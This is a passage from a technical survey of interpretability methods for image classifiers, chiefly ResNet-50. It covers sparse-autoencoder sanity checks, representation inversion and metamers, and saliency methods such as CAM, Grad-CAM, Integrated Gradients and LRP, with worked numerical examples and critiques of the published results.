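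The alignment score measures how close the weights that compute each logit are to the nearest feature direction. A good set of directions can still score low. For example, if the zebra logit combines stripes, ears and grass, the set could contain a direction for each of these but none that resembles the zebra weights.

### Testing whether the directions are real

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without recovering the features that produced them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations built from known features. Three of them explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

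Directions should also be stable, meaning that retraining the autoencoder produces similar ones. Fel and colleagues trained each autoencoder four times with different random starting values, paired up the directions from different runs, and averaged their similarity, where 1 means identical. They interpret the TopK score of 0.54 to mean that roughly half the directions reappear from one run to the next, but it could also mean that every direction shifts substantially. In either case, a visualised direction may have no counterpart after retraining, whereas a channel is fixed by the network's weights. Tying directions to averages of real activations limits how much they can differ between runs, but a stable method can still make the same error every time.

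One can also remove a direction and measure the change in the logits, as Sharma did for a selection of features. At the end of a ResNet, the logits are weighted sums of the averaged activations, so removing almost any direction changes them. Suppose a class weights A by 2 and B by −1. Removing one unit of the direction (1, 1) then lowers its logit by 2 − 1 = 1, whether or not the network uses (1, 1) as a single feature. The effect should therefore be larger than that of removing random directions of the same size.

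Korznikov and colleagues made a related comparison on real activations, using tests common in work on language models. They fixed either the autoencoder's directions or its pattern of activity at random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. Neither score is therefore good evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

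The autoencoder may also work properly but find structure that was already in the data. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training autoencoders on language models with random weights. A separate language model described each feature from examples, then used the description to judge where the feature was active in other text. In many settings, particularly with larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for random models as for trained ones.

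Features in random models mostly responded to one or a few specific words at every depth, while those in trained models became less tied to particular words in later layers. Heap and colleagues suggest that text contains sparse structure and that random weights largely preserve it.

The same could happen with photographs. Random filters respond differently to blue sky and dense foliage, so an autoencoder might find a clear "sky" feature in an untrained ResNet. Running the same method on a copy of the network with random weights, as in the randomisation tests of saliency maps, would show which directions depend on training. A feature that responds to wheels from many angles would be better evidence of learning than one for sky, if it doesn't also appear in the random copy.

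## How much of an image can be reconstructed from its representation?

Channels and directions each stand for one feature, whereas inversion reconstructs an image from all the activations of a layer together.

ResNet-50 unavoidably loses some information about an image. A photograph enters as 150,528 numbers, and the final linear layer receives only 2,048 averages. The network is piecewise linear, so very small changes to the pixels of almost any photograph affect the averages linearly. There are therefore at least 150,528 − 2,048 = 148,480 independent ways to change the pixels slightly without changing any of the averages. An inversion method produces one of the many images that share a representation, so what the reconstruction looks like depends partly on the method.

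### Searching for a matching image

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, treat inversion as an optimisation problem. If Φ(x) stands for the activations that a photograph x produces in a layer, they start from random noise and look for the image x′ that minimises

‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x)‖² / ‖Φ(x)‖² + λR(x′)

The first term measures how far the activations are from the target. R again penalises extreme pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels. The optimiser takes the same kind of gradient steps as in activation maximisation, but to match a given set of activations rather than to maximise an activation.

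Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed 100 ImageNet validation photographs from their representations at every layer of a network nearly identical to AlexNet. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers resembled the original photograph but became blurrier in deeper layers. Those from the last layers showed parts of the photograph in new arrangements, such as several copies of a flamingo at different positions and sizes.

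The penalty has a large effect on these pictures. In the last layer, the activations of the reconstructions differed from those of the photographs by 8.5% of the typical distance between two photographs. A penalty 100 times weaker reduced the difference to 5.3%, but the images then barely resembled natural photographs. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose the penalty partly by eye, because they wanted visually meaningful images.

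### Training a decoder

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, instead trained a second network, called a decoder, to turn activations φ back into images. Training minimises the squared difference between the pixels of the original and those of the decoder's output f(φ). The best possible decoder under this measure outputs an average:

f(φ) = E[x | Φ(x) = φ]

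This is the average of all natural images that produce the activations φ, with common images counting for more than rare ones.

For example, suppose a layer responds to the texture of grass but ignores its colour. Nine in ten photographs with these activations show fresh grass, with a green value of 0.8, and the tenth shows dry grass, with a green value of 0.3. The decoder outputs the average, 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75, for all of them. A viewer would see green grass and conclude that the layer encodes its colour, but the colour comes from the decoder's training photographs.

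Dosovitskiy and Brox interpret blur as a sign of what a representation ignores. This works when the images that match a representation differ widely, because their average is blurred. It fails for the grass, where the average is clear even though it is wrong for the dry lawn.

A decoder can add plausible detail that is missing from the representation. Decoders trained to reconstruct colour photographs from hand-designed edge descriptors of the greyscale versions often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly, although the descriptors contain no colour. Decoders for the last layers of AlexNet produced somewhat realistic images even from random activations that didn't come from any photograph.

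Changing the photograph can show which details come from the layer and which come from the decoder. Dosovitskiy and Brox recoloured a red apple green and blue, and could reconstruct the colour from AlexNet's 1,000 logits. A decoder that relied only on what apples usually look like would not have produced a blue one, so the logits must contain information about colour. Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from the late layers had lost colour and position, probably partly because they used an optimiser. A decoder can learn to use small differences in the activations that hardly affect the distance the optimiser minimises. Consistent with this, the decoder's reconstructions depended more on the many low logits than on the five highest.

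Dosovitskiy and Brox's follow-up, *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016), reduced the blur by adding a training term. The term rewards the decoder when a second network, trained to distinguish reconstructions from photographs, classifies a reconstruction as a photograph. The resulting images are sharper, but this doesn't show that the layer encodes the added detail, because the decoder may have filled in plausible details.

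### Sampling images that share a representation

Many images fit the same activations, so one can sample several and compare them. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (Nash, Kushman and Williams, 2018) does this with a model that generates images pixel by pixel.

Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, separate what a layer keeps from what it ignores. They first train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code c and reconstructs the image from it. A second network, t, receives this code and the layer's activations z = Φ(x), and computes

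v = t(c | z)

Training pushes v towards random noise that is independent of z, so v should hold only the information that z lacks. If the layer keeps an animal's species but not its pose, v holds the pose. Because t is invertible, one can then draw a new random v′ and run it backwards:

c′ = t⁻¹(v′ | z)

The autoencoder turns c′ into an image. Repeating this should give the same species in different poses.

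Rombach and colleagues compared two ResNet-50s, one trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and the other on stylised copies without their original textures. The method produced whole objects of the matching class from the ordinary network's representation of a patch of pure texture, but nothing recognisable from that network's representation of a stylised photograph. They conclude that the ordinary network relies on texture and the other on shape.

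The whole objects in the reconstructions are weak evidence on their own, because the method produces only images that resemble its training photographs, and few of those show only texture. The comparison between the networks is more convincing, because the same autoencoder can be used for both.

Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, used a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image by removing a little of it at each step. Theirs also takes a ResNet-50's 2,048 averages as input and learns to produce images that match them. They trained a separate diffusion model for each network, then generated several images from one photograph's averages.

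The background and the object's appearance varied widely between samples with a ResNet-50 trained on class labels, and less with ResNet-50s trained without labels (self-supervised learning). Bordes and colleagues infer that the representation contains whatever stays the same across samples and not what varies.

Both halves of this rule can fail. A feature may stay the same because the diffusion model always draws it, as with the green grass. Bordes and colleagues partly guarded against this by altering the photograph and checking whether the samples changed to match. When they zoomed out, removed the colour or changed the background's colours, the samples did so too for both kinds of network, so the representations contain this information.

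A feature may also vary between reconstructions because the diffusion model cannot generate it. Bordes and colleagues found that a diffusion model trained on ImageNet was bad at reconstructing the colour-coded maps that label objects in street scenes. A second diffusion model, trained on such maps, reconstructed them almost exactly from the same ResNet-50's representation, which shows that the representation contained the information.

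To check the match, Bordes and colleagues passed each sample back through the network and ranked 50,000 validation photographs by how close their averages were to the sample's. The original photograph's mean rank was between 1.00 and 1.16 for the self-supervised networks and 5.65 for the ordinary one. They explain that training on labels pulls photographs of the same class together, so a slight mismatch can change which photograph is nearest. That is plausible, but some of the variety in the ordinary network's samples could come from imperfect matches rather than from what the network ignores.

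A more recent method, *FeatInv* (2025), uses the activations at each grid position instead of their averages. It feeds them to Stable Diffusion, an existing image generator whose weights stay fixed, along with a prompt for "a high-quality, detailed, and professional image". The polished look of its pictures comes from the generator and the prompt, so it is not evidence about the classifier.

### Inverting adversarially trained ResNets

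Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, argue that penalties and decoders make an inversion less faithful, and used neither. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with one trained adversarially, meaning that an algorithm altered each training photograph to cause as much error as possible before the network learned from it. The alterations were small. The largest one allowed, if spread evenly over a 224×224 photograph, would change each colour value by about 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

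Each inversion started from a source photograph and changed it over 10,000 steps to bring its final averages as close as possible to those of an unrelated target photograph. With the adversarially trained network, the resulting image resembled the target, but with the standard network it often still looked like the source, even though its averages nearly matched the target's.

They also limited how much the source image's pixels could change. The standard network's averages came close to the target's after small changes. The adversarially trained network's averages came close only after changes far larger than any used in its training.

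The standard network can give two very different images nearly the same averages, and this one example is enough to prove it. The image looks like the source because the optimiser settles on a match near its starting point. The result also doesn't show that the averages contain little information about the target. The samples that Bordes and colleagues drew from the same layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 followed changes in size and colour.

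The logic is weaker for the adversarially trained network, since failing to find a match near the source doesn't prove that none exists. But the same optimiser easily found such matches for the standard network, which makes it less likely that it missed existing ones here. Engstrom and colleagues show the resemblance to the target in pictures but don't quantify it.

The clearer inversions also come from a different classifier, so they are not a clearer view of what the standard network encodes. The adversarially trained network was 57.9% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the standard one.

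### Metamers that people cannot recognise

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) measured resemblance by asking 22 people to sort model metamers into 16 categories by what they saw. A model metamer is an image that differs from a photograph but produces nearly the same activations at a chosen layer. Feather and colleagues made theirs by starting from white noise and minimising the difference in activations.

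They tested five standard classifiers, including ResNet-50. People recognised metamers of the early layers, but recognition declined with depth and was near chance (one in 16) for the deepest layers. The networks classified the metamers as accurately as the original photographs. A second group of 21 people did similarly badly with five networks trained on larger image collections.

In a residual network, an image whose representation matches a photograph's only at a convolution inside a block may not match it at later layers, because the skip connection goes around that convolution and can still carry differences between the two images to the addition. Feather and colleagues therefore used only points where all the paths have joined, such as the output of a block.

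Poor optimisation doesn't explain why people failed to recognise the metamers. The activations of a metamer and its photograph typically had a correlation close to 1, and the remaining differences did not predict which metamers people could recognise. Other optimisation procedures changed how the images looked, but recognition stayed poor. The late layers of these networks can therefore produce nearly the same activations for a photograph of a cat and an image that people wouldn't recognise as a cat.

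The optimiser still determines which of the equivalent images people see. The original photograph is one of them, but a search that starts from noise with no preference for natural images is unlikely to find it. A late layer can therefore yield noise in one study and a realistic dog in another, and this difference isn't evidence that either study is wrong. Feather and colleagues show how unnatural an equivalent image can be, while samples from a diffusion model show which natural images are roughly equivalent.

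Adversarial training also helps here. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises these experiments and reports that it improved recognition more than the other changes to training did. But in every network that Feather and colleagues tested, people recognised metamers from late layers much less often than photographs, which qualifies the impression that Engstrom and colleagues' pictures give.

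Feather and colleagues also found that people were better at recognising one network's metamers when other networks recognised them too. They conclude that each network has some invariances of its own. Consistent with this, *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that metamers of late layers in single networks were again unrecognisable, but images optimised to match several networks at once were easier to recognise. Each added network rules out some images that match the others. The clearer images therefore show what the networks have in common and are a poor guide to any one of them.

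### A network that loses nothing

Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon built a classifier, *i-RevNet* (2018), whose layers one can run backwards exactly. It resembles a ResNet, but each block works on two halves of its input, a and b. In simplified form, a block computes

(a, b) → (a, b + F(a))

and the halves swap roles from block to block. To undo this, one computes F(a) from the unchanged half and subtracts it. If a = 2, b = 5 and F(a) = a², the output is (2, 9), and 9 − 2² gives back 5. F itself need not be invertible. An ordinary residual block offers no such shortcut, because its output is ReLU(x + F(x)), and one would need x to compute the correction. Where a ResNet shrinks its grid and loses information, i-RevNet rearranges the numbers instead.

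In i-RevNet, the representation just before the classifier's last step determines every pixel of the input image. According to *PIE* (2021), which describes a related design, i-RevNet showed that a network can learn representations that generalise well on complicated problems without losing information.

A perfect reconstruction cannot show which information a classifier uses. If a zebra photograph has a date stamp in the corner, one can recover the date from i-RevNet's final representation, whether or not the date affects any logit. The reconstruction doesn't even show that the network has learned anything, because the subtraction that inverts i-RevNet's layers works equally well with random weights.

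Ordinary ResNets lose information, but their identity skip connections can also carry forward details that the classifier doesn't use. Being able to recover the background of a zebra photograph from stage 3 therefore doesn't show that the background affects the classification. To test that, one has to change the background and see whether the zebra logit changes.

### What to check in a reconstruction

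An inversion should match the original image's activations in the chosen layer, and this has to be checked by running the inversion back through the network. Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder minimises pixel error, so its output can be an average of several possible images, which may produce quite different activations from the photograph. Feather and colleagues required each generated image to match its original far more closely than random pairs of photographs match each other. Pairs from the same class would be a stricter baseline for late layers, where their activations are already similar.

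A reconstruction should also match the original image in the later layers. An exact match at a block's output guarantees this, but an approximate match doesn't. Suppose a photograph gives two activations, A = 3.0 and B = 2.8, and a logit is 10(A − B) = 2. A reconstruction with A = 2.95 and B = 2.85 has an error of less than 2% in each activation, but its logit is 1, half the correct value.

The network should also assign the reconstruction and the original image to the same class, as Feather and colleagues required. This check is weak on its own, because any two zebra photographs would usually pass it. Comparing all 1,000 logits is a stricter check.

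Finally, one should repeat the inversion with another penalty, decoder or starting image. If a detail changes, either the representation doesn't determine it or one of the methods failed to reproduce it. Details that stay the same are more likely to come from the representation, but two decoders trained on the same photographs may both have learned to make grass green. An unusual photograph, like the blue apple, is a better test because neither decoder is likely to make an apple blue by default.

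## How is a class score traced back to regions and pixels?

A saliency map scores regions or pixels by their importance to one logit. Importance can mean the part of the logit that comes from one position in the final feature grid, the change in the logit when a region is covered, the rate at which the logit changes with a pixel's value, or the share a pixel receives when a rule divides the logit among the pixels. Two maps of the same photograph can therefore disagree even when both are calculated correctly.

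### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

The last two steps of a ResNet make it easy to divide a logit among grid positions. Let Aₖ(i, j) be the activation of channel k at row i and column j of the final 7×7 grid, and wₖ the channel's weight for "zebra". The logit is the weighted sum of the channel averages plus a constant b:

logit = b + Σₖ wₖ · (1/49) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

Adding in a different order doesn't change the result, so one can sum over channels first:

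logit = b + (1/49) Σᵢⱼ M(i, j), where M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖAₖ(i, j)

M is the class activation map (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. Apart from the factor of 49, each value is exactly what its position contributes to the logit. Zhou and colleagues had to replace the last layers of AlexNet and VGG with an average and a linear layer and then train the networks further, which usually lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. A ResNet already ends with an average and a linear layer, so it needs no changes.

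Grad-CAM extends the idea to networks with other endings. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the gradient of the logit with respect to every activation in a chosen convolutional layer. They average it over positions to get one weight αₖ per channel, and compute

L(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ(i, j))

In the last layer of a ResNet, raising Aₖ(i, j) by δ raises the logit by wₖδ/49, whatever the position. Every gradient for channel k is therefore wₖ/49, and so is their average. Grad-CAM at this layer is CAM divided by 49, with negative values set to zero.

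Setting them to zero can matter a great deal. Here is a 2×2 grid with two channels and b = 0:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ (weight 1) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A₂ (weight −1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| CAM | 4 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The logit is 1 − 1 = 0 because the evidence for and against the class cancels out. CAM shows both, but Grad-CAM shows only the evidence for the class, as one bright corner. If A₂ were zero everywhere, the logit would be 1, but the Grad-CAM map would be the same.

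Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to keep only the features that support the class, and they expected negative values to belong mostly to other classes in the photograph. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the intended object and located it less accurately. The ReLU therefore makes sense for finding the object, but explaining the logit also requires the negative values.

In earlier layers, Grad-CAM is only an approximation, because it averages a channel's gradient, which varies across positions. Suppose a channel has activations of 4 and 0 at two positions, with gradients of 1 and −1. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient and adding the results gives a contribution of 4, but the average gradient is 0, so the channel disappears from the map. Selvaraju and colleagues found that a ResNet's maps became much less specific to each class when computed at shallower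 layers.

### From grid cells to pixels

CAM gives a 7 × 7 grid of values for a ResNet-50, while the photograph has 224 × 224 pixels. To overlay the grid on the photograph, the software enlarges it 32 times in each direction, usually by bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between neighbouring values with weighted averages of them. This step makes the outline of the highlighted area smooth, so a curve along the zebra's back is not evidence that the network follows the animal's outline.

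Zhou and colleagues found that a coarse grid made the maps less accurate for drawing boxes around objects. The original GoogLeNet, with a 7×7 grid, failed to name and locate the object within five guesses for 49.3% of photographs. A version they altered to end in a 14×14 grid failed for 43.0%, even though it was slightly worse at naming the object.

Enlarging the map also assigns each cell's value to the pixels beneath it, although the cell's receptive field is far wider, so a cell over the grass may be active because of the zebra next to it. CAM divides the logit exactly among cells but does not show which pixels made each cell active.

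### Occlusion and RISE

Occlusion tests pixels directly by changing them. It covers one patch of the photograph with a plain square, records how far the class score falls, and repeats this across the image. It needs no access to the network's weights or activations. However, a photograph with a grey square in it is unlike the images the network was trained on, which makes the network's response harder to interpret.

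Covering one patch at a time also misses the effect of covering several together. Suppose a photograph shows two zebras, and the score is 1 if at least one is visible and 0 otherwise. Covering either zebra alone leaves the score at 1, so occlusion gives both an importance of zero.

RISE covers many random regions at once and gives each pixel the average score of the versions in which it was visible. If each zebra is visible half the time, independently of the other, pixels on either zebra average 1. Background pixels average 0.75, the chance that at least one zebra is visible, so both zebras now stand out.

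RISE and occlusion are slow because they have to run the network many times. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) timed several methods on 100 photographs, using a ResNet-50 on one graphics processor. RISE took 626 seconds and occlusion took 368, compared with about 5 for Grad-CAM and less than 1 for a plain gradient.

### Gradients with respect to the pixels

The gradient map, the oldest of the fast methods, gives each pixel the gradient of the logit with respect to that pixel's value, usually as an absolute value. It requires only one backward pass. It measures how sensitive the logit is to a small change in the pixel, which can differ greatly from how much the pixel contributed. For example, if f(x) = min(x, 1) and x = 2, the gradient is 0 because a slight change in x doesn't affect the output, but setting x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

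In a ResNet, the gradient travels back along both the skip connection and the correction. For a single number, and as long as the sum is positive so that the final ReLU lets it through, a block with an identity skip connection gives

∂f/∂x = ∂f/∂y · (1 + F′(x))

If the gradient at the block's output is 2 and F′(x) is −0.25, the gradient at its input is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The 2 arrives unchanged over the skip connection, at the same channel and position, and the −0.5 comes through the correction. Over two blocks the factors multiply:

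(1 + F₁′)(1 + F₂′) = 1 + F₁′ + F₂′ + F₁′F₂′

These four terms match the four paths that Veit and colleagues counted.

Gradient maps usually look like scattered dots. Guided backpropagation produces much cleaner maps by also discarding negative gradients at each ReLU in the backward pass, but these maps no longer show the true gradient of the logit. For example, if an activation raises the logit by 3 through one later unit and lowers it by 3 through another, its true gradient is 0, but guided backpropagation drops the −3 and gives 3.

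When Selvaraju and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to a photograph of a cat and a dog, the images it produced for the two classes were nearly identical. Such images also hardly change when random weights replace the learned ones in the network's last layers. Selvaraju and colleagues still multiply guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM to get maps that are both sharp and specific to a class. Their map for "tiger cat" shows the cat's stripes, which they take as a sign that the stripes matter for that class. But Grad-CAM supplies the position, and the fine detail comes from guided backpropagation, which produces nearly the same detail for "boxer", a breed of dog. The stripes are therefore poor evidence of why the network predicted "tiger cat".

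SmoothGrad leaves the backward pass alone. It adds random noise to the photograph many times, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy and averages them:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/N) Σₙ ∇f(x + εₙ)

With enough copies, this is the gradient of the average logit over noisy versions of the photograph. Its maps are smoother because they describe a neighbourhood of images rather than one image.

### A grid pattern from downsampling

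Some of the dots in gradient maps are regular, and in a ResNet the projections help to explain why. At the start of stages 2, 3 and 4, the skip connection is a 1×1 convolution with a stride of 2. A 1×1 filter looks at one position at a time, and the stride makes it jump over every other row and column, so it reads one position in four. If the input is a 4×4 grid and the filter's weight is w, the gradient of the summed output with respect to the input has the rows

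(w, 0, w, 0), (0, 0, 0, 0), (w, 0, w, 0), (0, 0, 0, 0)

In *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) describe this problem in ResNet-50 and ResNet-34. They used gradient descent to invert two untrained versions of ResNet-34, the standard one and one that shrinks the grid more smoothly. The standard version left noise in the reconstruction. Neither network had been trained, so the noise must come from the architecture.

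In PyTorch's ResNet-50, the correction in the same block fills the gaps unevenly. It shrinks the grid using a 3×3 convolution with a stride of 2. The windows overlap, so some positions lie in one window, some in two and some in four. In the original ResNet-50, the correction begins with a 1×1 convolution with a stride of 2, which uses only the same quarter of the positions as the projection. The other three quarters of the previous stage's output therefore have no effect on anything that follows.

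A gradient map at that layer is zero at three out of four positions because the network does not use the values there. Smoothing away this pattern, which looks like a malfunction, makes the map more plausible but less faithful.

Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues encountered this trade-off in *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) when they tried to remove the pattern. They replaced every strided convolution except the first with two ordinary 3×3 convolutions with bilinear downsampling between them, and trained these replacements to reproduce the original outputs. The altered ResNet-50 was almost as accurate as the original (76.05% against 76.15%), and its maps contained less noise.

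Herdt and colleagues then compared the original and altered networks with insertion and deletion scores, using DeepLIFT, a method that measures contributions relative to a baseline image. Averaged over layers and three ResNets trained on ImageNet, the altered networks' insertion score was 2.1% higher (better) and their deletion score 11.8% higher (worse). They suggest that the original networks rely on fewer pixels because of their strided convolutions, while the altered ones use the pixels more evenly. If so, the smoother maps describe the altered networks correctly and the original ones less well.

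They also tried leaving the network unchanged and averaging only the gradient over four slightly shifted positions. This raised the deletion score even more, by 16.2%.

The same experiments support looking at layers between the input and the final grid. In six of eight comparisons, the best-scoring map was of a hidden layer rather than the pixels. However, hidden layers had an advantage because there were many to choose from and only one input.

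Muzellec and colleagues treat the fine patterns as noise. In ResNet50V2, a later variant of ResNet-50, they found that fine patterns in the gradient increased sharply at each max pooling layer between blocks. An untrained copy showed a similar trend, and replacing max pooling with average pooling reduced the effect. The standard ResNet-50 has only one max pooling layer, near the input, so its strided convolutions are probably the larger cause.

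Muzellec and colleagues' remedy, FORGrad, removes the highest spatial frequencies from the gradient before the saliency method uses it. For each network and method, they chose the cut-off that gave the best insertion score minus deletion score, then tested it on other photographs. This difference rose from 0.18 to 0.28 for the plain gradient and from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad. Most methods hardly changed on another measure, which compares the saliency scores of random groups of pixels with the effect of replacing those pixels. The researchers had not tuned the cut-off for this measure, but they attribute the result to its bias towards fine patterns.

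They also report that the filtered gradient predicts the effect of small changes to a photograph almost as well as the full gradient does. Their conclusion that the fine waves carry no information slightly overstates this result. The full gradient is exact for a small enough change, so the fine waves correctly describe the network's sensitivity to fine patterns. The test shows that this sensitivity matters little for the changes they tried.

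### Adding up gradients along a path

In the example of min(x, 1), the gradient was zero at x = 2 but not on the way there. Integrated Gradients makes use of this. It starts from a baseline image x′, such as a plain grey one, moves in a straight line to the photograph x, and adds up the gradients:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

With a baseline of 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Its average is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the full difference between f(2) and f(0). This always holds, and researchers call it completeness:

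Σᵢ IGᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

Pixel scores are therefore relative to the baseline, and changing the baseline can change any of them. The formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a pixel with the same value in both images scores zero. With a black baseline, the zebra's black stripes score zero, however much the network depends on them. Many programs set the baseline to zeros after standardising the colours, which corresponds to grey, so pixels of that grey score zero instead.

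Completeness doesn't determine how the total is divided. For f = x₁x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the straight path gives x₁ and x₂ 0.5 each. A path that raises x₁ to 1 before changing x₂ gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, which also adds up to the total of 1.

Integrated Gradients scores also depend on how the network behaves on images far from the photograph, because the path passes through them. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, show this with functions of two inputs. They moved a small bump in the function around a circle, always far from the point they were explaining. The scores changed substantially when the bump crossed the line from the baseline to that point. On ImageNet photographs, most of the total attribution built up early in the path, while the image was still close to the baseline.

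Their own method, Reveal-IG, replaces each image on the path with a cloud of noisy images. The path starts with pure noise that covers the usual range of colour values and ends with slight noise around the photograph. At each step, the method measures the average logit over the cloud and assigns the changes in this average to the pixels. It is complete for the average logit, though not exactly for the logit of the clean photograph. The distant bump still had an effect, but a weaker one. Reveal-IG takes about 1.1 seconds per map for a ResNet-50, compared with 0.165 seconds for Integrated Gradients.

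Murphy and Shrestha tested the methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using PyTorch's more accurate ResNet-50. When they ranked pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, Reveal-IG had an insertion-minus-deletion score of 0.196, SmoothGrad 0.165, Integrated Gradients 0.080 and the plain gradient 0.021. Blur-IG, which follows a path from a blurred photograph to a sharp one, did about as well as Reveal-IG, with 0.199. When they ranked pixels by positive scores only, Reveal-IG reached 0.234, while SmoothGrad dropped to 0.020. SmoothGrad scores therefore contain useful information in their size but very little in their sign.

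A stricter test removes random sets of pixels and measures how well the sum of their scores predicts the change in the logit. The best method tested, Reveal-IG, had a correlation of only 0.080, where 1 would be perfect. Integrated Gradients had 0.020. Its scores add up by construction to the total difference in the logit between the image and the baseline, but they barely predict the change when only some of the pixels are removed.

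### Passing the logit back layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, is the method that VITAL uses to weight its activations. It treats the logit as a quantity called relevance and passes it back from each layer to the one before. If unit j has relevance Rⱼ and receives wᵢⱼaᵢ from input i, where aᵢ is the input's activation and wᵢⱼ the weight, then

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (wᵢⱼaᵢ / Σₖ wₖⱼaₖ) · Rⱼ

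The shares of each unit's inputs add up to 1, so total relevance stays the same from layer to layer if the constants count as inputs. Relevance is positive for parts of the image that raised the logit and negative for parts that lowered it, as Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024) explain in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*.

This rule gives extreme values when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit receives 5 and −4.9, the rule divides each by their sum, 0.1, so the inputs get 50 and −49 times the unit's relevance. The ε-rule reduces this problem by moving the denominator away from zero. With ε = 0.1, the multiples fall to 25 and −24.5, but they now add up to 0.5, so half of the relevance is lost. The z⁺ rule instead counts only positive contributions. The input that contributed 5 then gets all the relevance, and the map can no longer show evidence against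 the class.

Without such remedies, LRP in a ReLU network assigns each input a relevance equal to its activation times its gradient. Suppose Rⱼ is unit j's activation times its gradient gⱼ. For an active unit, the activation equals the denominator in the LRP rule, so the two cancel and leave Rᵢ = aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ, where the sum is the gradient for input i. Basic LRP therefore has the same noise as the gradient, and the other rules are ways of suppressing it.

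A residual block raises a question that these rules were not written for. Where the skip connection and the correction meet, how much relevance should go to each? Otsuki and colleagues divide it by absolute size. If the skip connection delivers s and the correction delivers m, the shares are

skip: |s| / (|s| + |m|), correction: |m| / (|s| + |m|)

Suppose the output has a relevance of 1, the skip connection delivers 3 and the correction −1, so their sum is 2. Here is what the ratio rule gives, beside three alternatives:

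| Rule | Skip connection | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed shares | 3/2 = 1.5 | −1/2 = −0.5 | 1 |
| Ratio of absolute sizes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1 |
| Equal halves | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Everything to the correction | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Otsuki and colleagues stress that their method conserves total relevance. In the 100 photographs they checked, the relevance at each of three depths added up to the network's predicted probability. This confirms that their program works as intended, but every rule in the table would pass the same check, so conservation gives no reason to prefer one of them.

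Signed shares agree with the gradient, which passes unchanged through an addition to both branches. They also show that the correction lowered the activation from 3 to 2. But they become unstable when the branches nearly cancel. For branch values of 3 and −2.9, the signed shares are 30 and −29, while the ratio rule gives about 0.51 and 0.49.

The drawback of this stability is that the ratio rule gives positive relevance to a correction that reduced the activation. Otsuki and colleagues use the z⁺ rule within the correction. If the −1 is the sum of inputs contributing 2 and −3, the input that contributed 2 receives the whole 0.25. This is defensible because that input did raise the activation, but the input that contributed −3 receives nothing even though it had a larger effect.

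On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50, their method had an insertion-minus-deletion score of 54.5 (on a scale where the class probability runs from 0 to 100), compared with 37.1 for Grad-CAM and 1.1 for standard LRP. The ratio rule accounts for only a small part of this lead, since the method still scored 51.7 when it split relevance into equal halves and 51.0 when it gave no relevance to identity skip connections.

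A much larger part came from a final step that rounds the map to eight levels. In a version without relevance on the identity skip connections, rounding raised the score from 37.6, which is about the same as Grad-CAM's, to 51.0. Rounding removes distinctions between pixels and adds no information about the network, so the gain suggests the score depends partly on how the highlighted pixels are arranged.

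Scores for the same method also differ a great deal between studies. All of these are insertion minus deletion for a version of ResNet-50, multiplied by 100:

| Method | Muzellec and colleagues | Murphy and Shrestha | Otsuki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 18 | 2.1 | not tested |
| SmoothGrad | 23 | 16.5 | not tested |
| Integrated Gradients | 24 | 8.0 | −1.1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 31 | not tested | 5.7 |
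| Grad-CAM | 31 | not tested | 37.1 |
| RISE | 41 | not tested | not tested |
| Reveal-IG | not tested | 19.6 | not tested |
| LRP with the ratio rule | not tested | not tested | 54.5 |

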